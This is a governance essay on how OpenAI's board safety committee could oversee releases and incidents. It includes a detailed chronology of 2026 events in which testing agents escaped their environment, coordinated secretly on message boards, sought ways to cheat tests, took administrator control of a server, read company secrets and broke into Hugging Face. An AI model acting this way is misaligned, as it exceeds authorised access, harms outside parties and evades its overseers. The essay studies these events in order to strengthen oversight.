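Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the next version's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was good at staying within its authorised scope. If the press account of the fault is right, a close successor lost some of the behaviour that had helped to justify Astra's release. A committee therefore can't approve a family of models once and treat later versions as minor updates.

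The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI was willing to give up a launch, but not who. The executives may have acted before the matter reached the SSC, the SSC may have asked for the delay, or the executives may have acted because they expected the committee to refuse. In the last case, the committee would have succeeded, but its record would not show it. Minutes of the SSC's September meetings would probably settle the question for both models. OpenAI later sold GPT-6.2 Astra, so it held back one version but continued the line.

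### A veto, or a decision for executives?

Some safety decisions are made too quickly for a committee of part-time directors, which is an argument for leaving them to executives. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capability on the evening of 6 August and announced it, along with new restrictions, the next day. Under its monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about a model in training is false.

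The directors' veto applies only to releasing a model, which seldom has to happen within hours. Stopping a model can be urgent, but a company can let any senior engineer do that and still require directors' consent for a release. Urgent repairs to a model already on sale are an exception, and a committee can authorise them in advance.

Expertise is also a reason to let executives decide, up to a point. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, and five directors can't match their knowledge. Directors may block a useful model because they misread a test. Astra's ability to find software flaws, for example, helps the people who repair them, so every month of delay leaves flaws unrepaired. But a director doesn't need the engineers' expertise to see that they haven't tested the version they want to sell. Directors should also decide how much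 risk the public should bear.

The strongest argument against a veto, which its supporters tend to neglect, is that it blurs accountability. When a chief executive decides alone, everyone knows whom to blame. When a committee must agree, executives may send it doubtful cases, assuming that directors will catch any mistake, while directors may assume that executives would not have recommended a bad model. Directors who approved a release also have a reason to defend it later, and if the model causes harm, they may have to investigate their own decision. Written reasons help clarify who is responsible, and outside investigators would help with the conflict of interest.

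Commercial pressure is the main argument for a veto. OpenAI's finance chief has told staff that the company will be publicly listed in 2027 or sooner, according to a report the coalition cites, and a missed launch would be hard to explain to new investors. Executives sometimes resist this pressure. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and new monitoring that it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, but it did so in the weeks after a public embarrassment. A veto is more useful when nothing has gone wrong recently and a rival has just released a better model.

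A veto also makes review routine. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in the Musk trial about a deployment of GPT-4 and the role of OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". If a company skips the review whenever a model seems harmless, it relies on the judgement that the review is supposed to check.

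On balance, the arguments support giving directors a narrow veto. Executives can decide on routine updates, where their speed and knowledge matter most and mistakes are easier to reverse. Directors' consent is worth the delay when a model reaches the highest threshold, when the company wants to relax a safeguard because of a competitor, or when the company has no written standard for a danger the model poses. GPT-6 Astra met the first and third conditions.

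## Overseeing incidents and internal use between releases

A veto over releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) stated that it never intended to release that model, so the company had no release decision to bring to the SSC.

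### What a release review leaves out

A committee that meets about releases sees a model near the end of its development, after the company has trained it, tested it and perhaps let staff use it. Harm can arise at any of these stages. Testing can be risky because evaluators often switch off a model's protections.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The models were therefore most dangerous at a stage that a release committee would not normally examine.

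Directors need to know what the models did during a test as well as how they scored, but even a board paper about this test might have shown them only a score. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, mostly while looking for ways to cheat.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to internal deployment, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, largely covers models deployed outside the company. Even the Preparedness Framework's review would have come too late, because it takes place before employees use a model, and OpenAI believed the prototype was still sealed in its research environment.

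### Who knew what, and when

The dates come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The right-hand column shows only what people at the company knew at the time and leaves out what investigators found later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents on a shared internal server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
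| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | The leaders handling the incident, who were unaware of the message board |
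| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations | The staff who approved the restart, whom OpenAI has not named |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI had learned of the attack by the next day, but not of its own part in it |
| 19 July | Another security alert led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs | Responders, who saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
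| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet. The people who responded on 27 June also knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the server failure eight days later did not. They repaired the server, removed the credentials the agents had been sharing and let testing resume, without realising that agents had been cooperating for weeks.

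On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw that the agents had exploited. Public sources don't show whether anyone told the SSC that week. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

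METR examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports OpenAI's dates for July. It describes a main message board that began on the evening of 8 July and another that began about five hours earlier, which fits the first message in OpenAI's log for that day. It dates the start of the attack to 11 July, with most activity over by the end of 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack. The one small discrepancy is that METR dates the start of the new test runs to 7 July in one passage and 8 July in another.

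METR can't confirm the earlier dates. Almost every transcript it read came from 7 July or later, and its agreed scope excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. It had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence for what staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose response is in question. However, the dates reflect badly on the company, which makes them more believable.

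OpenAI has not explained why staff made the choices they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning. The staff who responded on 27 June may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal during a hacking test. OpenAI's own verdict also varies slightly. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more harshly said that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

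### What OpenAI has said about the committee

OpenAI has made three specific statements about the SSC's part in the response, all on one web page. When it announced the incident on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls and their impact. In an update on 28 July, it promised to discuss the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. By early August, it was also describing the review as taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee".

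By 9 September, OpenAI (2026) had replaced that last statement with a link to its findings, probably as a routine update because the review had ended. The findings don't describe what the oversight involved. In the technical report, OpenAI says that its repairs and investigation went through its "established safety governance processes", and describes the SSC's role in general terms. It adds that the teams handling the incident reported regularly to executive leadership, but does not say whether directors questioned the responders, read a draft or asked for changes.

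The public record contains even less about the weeks before 20 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, and asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on its mission. It is unclear whether OpenAI has done so. Christiano, who joined the committee in September, wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took these issues, but did not say when they had heard about the incident.

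Kolter's right to see what the commercial company's board sees would have helped on 27 June only if someone had told that board about the event. Whether a board learns of an event like this depends mainly on whether the on-call engineer tells anyone outside her team.

### A draft escalation rule

OpenAI is adding an escalation procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The procedure will define triggers by severity, including unauthorised cooperation between agents, and specify who may pause work and who may approve a restart. This addresses much of what went wrong in June and July. But the published outline doesn't require staff to tell the SSC at any stage, so executives could handle an incident from start to finish without the committee knowing.

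A board could close that gap with a rule like the one below. It applies to training, testing and internal deployment, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

| Level | Trigger | What staff must do | What the committee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A model gets past a limit on its network access, or agents communicate in a way the company did not permit | Tell the escalation officer the same day | A one-page note to the chair within 24 hours |
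| Serious | A model takes administrator control of a company system, alters records of its own actions, or enters an outsider's system without permission | Pause the run within 30 minutes, then tell the officer | A call to every member within four hours |
| Restart | Management wants to resume work that it paused after a serious event | Keep the work paused | A written account of the cause, the repairs and every related notice from the past six months; two members must agree to the restart |

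The rule names one escalation officer and a deputy. The officer must not run the model's training, tests or launch, and only the committee can dismiss her. If she cannot tell which level applies, she uses the higher one. If no director replies to a restart request, the work stays paused.

The 24-hour deadline matches Boeing's target, and the 30-minute limit matches OpenAI's current rule for severe alerts. On 19 July, before OpenAI had that rule, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as access keys.

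The SSC may need a new power to enforce the restart clause, because its agreement with California mentions halting releases but not halting anything else. The commercial company could add the clause to its contract with the nonprofit.

### Running the rule against the chronology

A fair test of the rule uses only what staff knew on each date.

| Date | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Nothing, because nobody had noticed the first message |
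| About 26 May | The chair receives a notice by about 27 May |
| 27 June | The chair receives a second notice by 28 June |
| 5 July | Every member hears that day, and the tests stop |
| 7 July | The tests restart only if two members agree, after reading an account that lists the May and June notices |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack |
| 19 July | Staff pause the runs by about 12:33 UTC, and every member hears that day |
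| 20 July | Every member hears that the agents had attacked an outside company |

The rule would therefore have brought the matter to the SSC's chair more than six weeks before the attack. He might reasonably have done nothing in May, when the evidence was one team's report of odd behaviour during training. Still, early action would have been especially valuable, because each week of delay may have given the model more practice at unauthorised communication. The agents that set up the new message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to this model.

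The strongest opportunity for oversight was the restart. The tests had already stopped, so keeping them stopped for another few days would have caused relatively little disruption. The written account would have brought together the events of May, June and July, which apparently no one at OpenAI had done. A director could then have asked, without needing to understand hacking, whether the monitors OpenAI used on its training runs would also cover the restarted tests.

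The answer might have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because it is based on the system OpenAI was using in late August, which the company had improved using what it learned from the incident. The version available on 7 July might have missed the first signs.

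A delay alone might also have achieved little. In July the agents used a flaw that was new to OpenAI and separate from the one it had just repaired. If directors had delayed the tests for a week and then approved them unchanged, the agents might have found the same flaw a week later. The rule gives directors a chance to impose conditions, but they still have to work out which conditions would be useful.

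### Incidents the rule was not written for

The triggers above match the events of May to July partly because those events suggested them, so two other incidents from 2026 make a better test.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain counts three incidents and attributes them to an accident that left the models in an environment without proper isolation. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April. According to Axios, Anthropic found the evidence after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The rule would not have helped Anthropic's directors in April, because it depends on someone noticing. It is unclear what those directors heard before the public did, or whether the company's safety and risk committee existed by then.

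The Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access in June, the company learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. These dates are less certain than those for Hugging Face, because it is unclear whether OpenAI has published a comparable technical report. The rule could not have shortened the delay between June and August, because staff did not know about the access. But under the rule, every SSC member would have been told within hours of the discovery in August, and directors could then have asked why the government had not yet heard. No account has emerged of whether the SSC knew before 10 September.

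Both cases suggest two additions. The company should tell an affected outsider within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, unless the committee agrees to a delay. After a serious incident elsewhere, the escalation officer should check whether the company's own models have done something similar. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, which gave any developer that had been running hacking agents that week good reason to search its own logs. If OpenAI had searched its logs on 17 July, it might have found the link up to three days earlier and prevented the further damage of 19 July.

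### How many alarms can directors take?

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack. At that scale, even a good monitor would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents, and five of them do something that directors should hear about. The monitor catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless agents. It would then raise about 50 false alerts and four correct ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

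If the company forwarded all 54 alerts to its directors, they would soon stop reading them, so the draft rule depends on what responders confirm. At half an hour each, checking the alerts takes 27 hours of staff time. If responders rule out 45 false alarms and keep all the real ones, directors receive nine notices, four of which matter. Part-time directors could manage nine one-page notices, though these figures are invented.

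Pausing a run requires a lower standard of proof than telling the board, because waiting can be costly. If a needless pause costs a company $1 million and a break-in costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%. A responder who sees a 5% chance should therefore pause the run, even though 19 out of 20 such pauses will prove unnecessary. If executives judge her by the result, they will conclude that she overreacts, and she may wait next time.

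The staff who let the run continue on 27 June should be judged by the same standard. A fair judgement of their decision depends on how many similar alerts had proved harmless, even though the decision looks bad in hindsight. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This could mean that staff had good reason to expect another harmless episode, or that they had grown used to a danger. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many such alerts it received that spring and how it resolved them.

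### When staff would rather not report

Employees have several reasons not to report an incident under an escalation rule. A report stops a colleague's experiment, takes up the reporter's evening and may expose her own mistake. She can avoid reporting without lying by recording an escape as a "configuration issue" and closing the alert.

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees around the end of September 2026 may have made other employees more inclined to stay silent. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company's stated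 reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had earlier asked for that access to be removed.

OpenAI, by contrast, told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the three on keeping outside evaluators and remained committed to them. Neither side has published enough evidence to show who is right.

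Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter of 8 October to the SSC, among other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company's statements about the dismissals have left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are parties to the dispute, so this is weak evidence of how current staff feel. But employees could become cautious even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because they can't see which conduct led to the dismissals.

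The SSC is well placed to look into this dispute. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers say they dealt with outside organisations in discussion with board members and senior executives. Directors should know whether that is true. It is unclear whether the committee has replied to the letter or interviewed anyone.

A company can also make its rule harder to avoid. Triggers should be facts, such as "the model reached the internet", because a responder can too easily decide that an incident isn't a "significant concern". The alert system can copy every closed alert to the escalation officer, so that nobody has to decide to report it. The company should not punish employees for false alarms they report in good faith, and should let them contact the committee's chair directly if the officer doesn't act.

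The officer can then check a random sample of closed alerts each quarter. Someone from outside the security team should choose the sample, since the people who closed the alerts have an interest in which ones she reads.

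## Getting information that management does not control

An escalation officer who samples closed alerts gives directors one check on what staff tell them, but she works for the company and relies on records its staff wrote. Directors can also learn from internal auditors, outside evaluators, employees who raise concerns, and audits required by law or agreement. How independent each source is from management depends on who pays, who picks the people, what they can see, and who reads their findings first.

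### Internal audit

In corporate governance, an internal audit function is a permanent team that examines whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to executives. The company pays the team, but the board approves its plan of work. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most capable models should each have one.

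He starts from the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes and most listed companies have adopted. It divides the work on risk among three groups:

- The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer they include the researchers who train a model.
- Risk and compliance specialists help those people, monitor them and challenge their decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has roughly this role.
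- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and take no part in it themselves.

The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. An auditor at Clovis, for example, could have told the directors that the response rate on their slides did not follow the trial's protocol. Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI developer could ask why staff never tested a certain capability, or sit in on the meeting where a team interprets a worrying score. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, since a pause costs so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

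Such a team might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring that the Hugging Face incident exposed. An auditor would only have needed to compare a list of where agents ran with a list of where they were monitored, which requires no understanding of hacking. But the auditor would have had to do this before July, and OpenAI may not have had the lists.

Schuett cites studies from other industries in which internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies support his case only modestly, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors.

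### Designing the audit team

Schuett left open how a developer would set up the team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, starting with what the auditors should examine.

An audit of a model checks whether its evaluations and safeguards work as staff claim. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and its findings go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods. An audit of the systems around the model covers security, monitoring and incident response, and uses many methods from ordinary IT auditing. An audit of governance checks whether the right people made decisions with the right information, so it could also test whether the safety committee receives the papers it is due under its terms of reference.

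Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid longest, but they can mislead when used alone. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when attackers broke in through flaws it knew about but had not fixed.

Gomez and colleagues favour having the company employ a head of audit, who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees can examine the most sensitive material without taking it outside the company's secure systems, and the outsiders add expertise and credibility. A company can also start with outsiders and hire its own staff later. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

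Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three more models before its auditors returned to the same subject. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which fits between releases, but its conclusions are more limited.

The strength of an audit also depends on what the auditors can see. Policies show them what the company intends, interviews and incident records show what staff do, and logs and test results show how models behave. Auditors who can read only the policies should tell the board that their conclusion covers only what the company intends.

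Internal auditors usually report to the audit committee, which at OpenAI would be the commercial company's Audit & Risk Committee. OpenAI could therefore have an independent audit team that never reports to the SSC. Zico Kolter could hear the team's findings by attending the Audit & Risk Committee's meetings, but he could not decide what the team audits. A clause letting the SSC set part of the audit plan and giving it a copy of every safety finding would fix this.

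Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows people down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so he recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

It is unclear which developers now have an internal audit team that examines model safety. In a 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett found none, judging from public information. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little sign that developers' checks extended to governance as a whole. Google, Meta and Microsoft probably have internal auditors, as listed companies usually do, but they may examine only finance and IT. The internal checking teams promised in the White House Accord could become full internal audit teams if they report to the board. The charter of each company's audit committee would be the first place to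 check whether internal auditors examine model safety.

### Why it matters who gets an evaluator's report first

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a company's monitor misses one attack in five. If the report goes to management under the contract, executives can dispute it, ask for another test, repair the monitor, and tell directors six weeks later that an evaluator found a weakness and staff fixed it. All of that could be true, but directors would not know whether the repair had worked or whether the company had released a model in the meantime.

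If the evaluator sends the report to the committee and management on the same day, executives can still make all of those arguments, and they should, because evaluators make mistakes. But the directors will have read the original finding and can ask the evaluator whether the repair fixes the problem. Management also can no longer withhold findings it considers minor.

Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports do not guarantee that directors get information management does not control, because the company's policy does not clearly require anyone to send them the reviewers' comments.

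Such reviewers may also depend on management for evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. Anthropic answered questions in writing and in interviews, and filled in a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. METR then judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. This review went deeper than reading the finished report, but METR mostly relied on Anthropic's answers without inspecting the sensitive evidence behind them.

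### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, which is too late to catch an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Many dangers also depend on the company's practices, such as how staff respond to an alarm, and evaluators can't learn about those by testing the model alone.

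Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

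On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio and was in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit, is a more independent choice than Accenture, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's safety and risk committee will receive anything from METR that the public does not.

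OpenAI took longer. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix findings before they are published. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is no reason to keep the finding from directors. On 16 November, OpenAI named the four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They share a label but work under different terms.

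| Assessor | Who pays | What it can see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Not established |
| METR, at Anthropic | Not established; Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits fund themselves | Employee-like access | The public |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Not established | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | The public, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
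| METR, at OpenAI | Not established | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not established |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | A handful of models, and selected tests of their behaviour | The SSC in full; the public in part |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Not established | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; it also publishes |

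#### What Transluce sends to the SSC

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the best evidence so far that a safety committee will receive outside findings that management has not edited. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, but the SSC is to receive the full version.

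The two versions could differ greatly. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If its complete findings cover that model, as "complete" implies, the committee will learn things that the public cannot. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so evidence about internal models is the kind directors have lacked.

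Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the SSC if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. It will publish which requests OpenAI granted and which it declined. Directors can use the refusals to decide what to examine next.

Management still has a good deal of control, because OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Even a complete report can't include evidence that the team never saw, a limit that also appeared in the earlier calculation about handovers.

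It is unclear whether the other three assessors must also send the SSC their complete findings. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among the protocols for the whole programme, so these assessors may at least have the same right to complain.

#### Can the assessors talk to staff?

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors could read the company's internal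 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes an employee's doubt about a test the hardest thing for Apollo to report, because there may be no document to support it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It is not established whether the condition also applies to what Apollo tells the SSC.

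The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

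The contract would show who is right about the scope. The dispute is also an early test of whether the SSC will use its position. Its directors could ask both sides for their accounts and press OpenAI to widen the access. It is unclear whether Apollo has asked them to.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. That seems right. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro reported, and the Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. That is a lower standard than Altman's promise, and OpenAI has made a real start on meeting it.

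### Staff who report concerns

Employees can tell directors about problems that no auditor thought to look for. For example, some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Employees are already paid and already have access, so the open questions are whether they dare to report problems and who receives their reports.

At Anthropic, staff report possible breaches of the scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which works poorly if a report is about that officer's own decisions. In version 2 of the policy, Anthropic promised a way to take such reports to at least one director. It is unclear whether version 3.4, the latest found, still includes this. Anthropic also planned a separate, more detailed policy on reporting noncompliance, but it is unclear which version of it is in force.

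California's SB 53 gives employees a reporting channel that the company cannot abolish. Large developers must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

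Directors get the reports themselves, which is better than a summary from the scaling officer. But the right covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work might not qualify.

Quarterly delivery is also slow. At OpenAI, the first unauthorised internet access that staff noticed happened around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report made in that period might not have reached directors until after the attack. Companies are free to deliver reports faster, and a committee could ask to receive them within a day.

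At OpenAI, the developer under SB 53 is probably the commercial company, so the reports would go to its directors. Kolter should be able to see them through his access to that board's safety information, and the committee should arrange for him to pass them on to any member who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

A reporting channel is of little use if employees think they will lose their jobs for using it. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals. Schuett proposes internal auditors as a contact for worried staff, because they are independent of management but can still keep dangerous information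 inside the company. A committee without auditors could give this role to its own lawyer or analyst.

### Required audits

The auditor clause in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the most useful to directors, because the outside auditor's reports are to go to the board committee. But no law enforces the clause, and each company chooses its own auditor and timetable.

State law may go further, but it is unclear whether Illinois SB 315 has put an audit duty into force, when any such duty begins or who receives the report. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would regulate auditors more than developers. It is also unclear whether that bill became law. For a safety committee, the most important provision would be the one that names the report's recipient, since a report that goes only to management or a regulator might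 never reach the directors.

Directors can also learn from lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the state may count incidents differently from the company. But SSC members can compare the state's count with the number of incidents management reported to them, and ask about any they had not heard of.

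### Objections to outside checks

One objection to giving auditors full access is that they could leak what they see, and a stolen model could do enormous harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving people access in tiers, for limited periods, on closely monitored computers inside the company. OpenAI did something similar when it let Apollo study the written reasoning of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, under limits on time and quantity. These precautions answer much of the objection and show that a company can restrict what auditors take away without restricting what they examine. Secrecy is an even weaker reason to withhold findings from directors, who are already responsible for the company's secrets.

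An auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. In financial auditing, the company pays the auditor but the audit committee hires and dismisses it, which reduces the problem without removing it. A safety committee with a budget could hire and dismiss safety evaluators in the same way. Nonprofit evaluators that refuse payment avoid the problem, but they must find money elsewhere and still depend on the company's goodwill. Transluce, for example, hopes for broader access in early 2027 and needs OpenAI to agree. Goodfire has a stronger conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

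**The outside teams are small.** When METR's team started at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. The staffing at OpenAI supports his objection. Apollo's six people will put in 24 person-months during their four months there, while the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI would put in 800. An outside team that small can test a few important claims well, but a lack of reported problems in areas it did not test is not evidence of safety. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both.

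An audit can falsely reassure directors, because an auditor can confirm that staff ran every test, wrote every report and held every meeting while the model remains dangerous. Schuett notes a related worry from financial auditing, that companies may care more about appearing to have an audit than about its substance. Directors can guard against this by asking for some direct evidence in every audit. For example, auditors who check that staff reviewed the safeguards could also try to break through them. The audit report should state which dangers nobody examined.

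None of these objections justifies relying on management alone, but together they favour a few well-chosen checks over many shallow ones. Directors who receive five unconnected reports may stop reading them closely, a problem auditors call assurance fatigue. Schuett recommends that a company coordinate its internal and external checks so that they use the same terms and leave no gaps. The committee should oversee that coordination, because an executive who merges the reports could obscure disagreements between them.

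### Ranking the sources

The ranking below is a judgement of how much each source reduces directors' dependence on management, based mainly on who chooses the subject and who controls the evidence.

| Rank | Source | What management still controls | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
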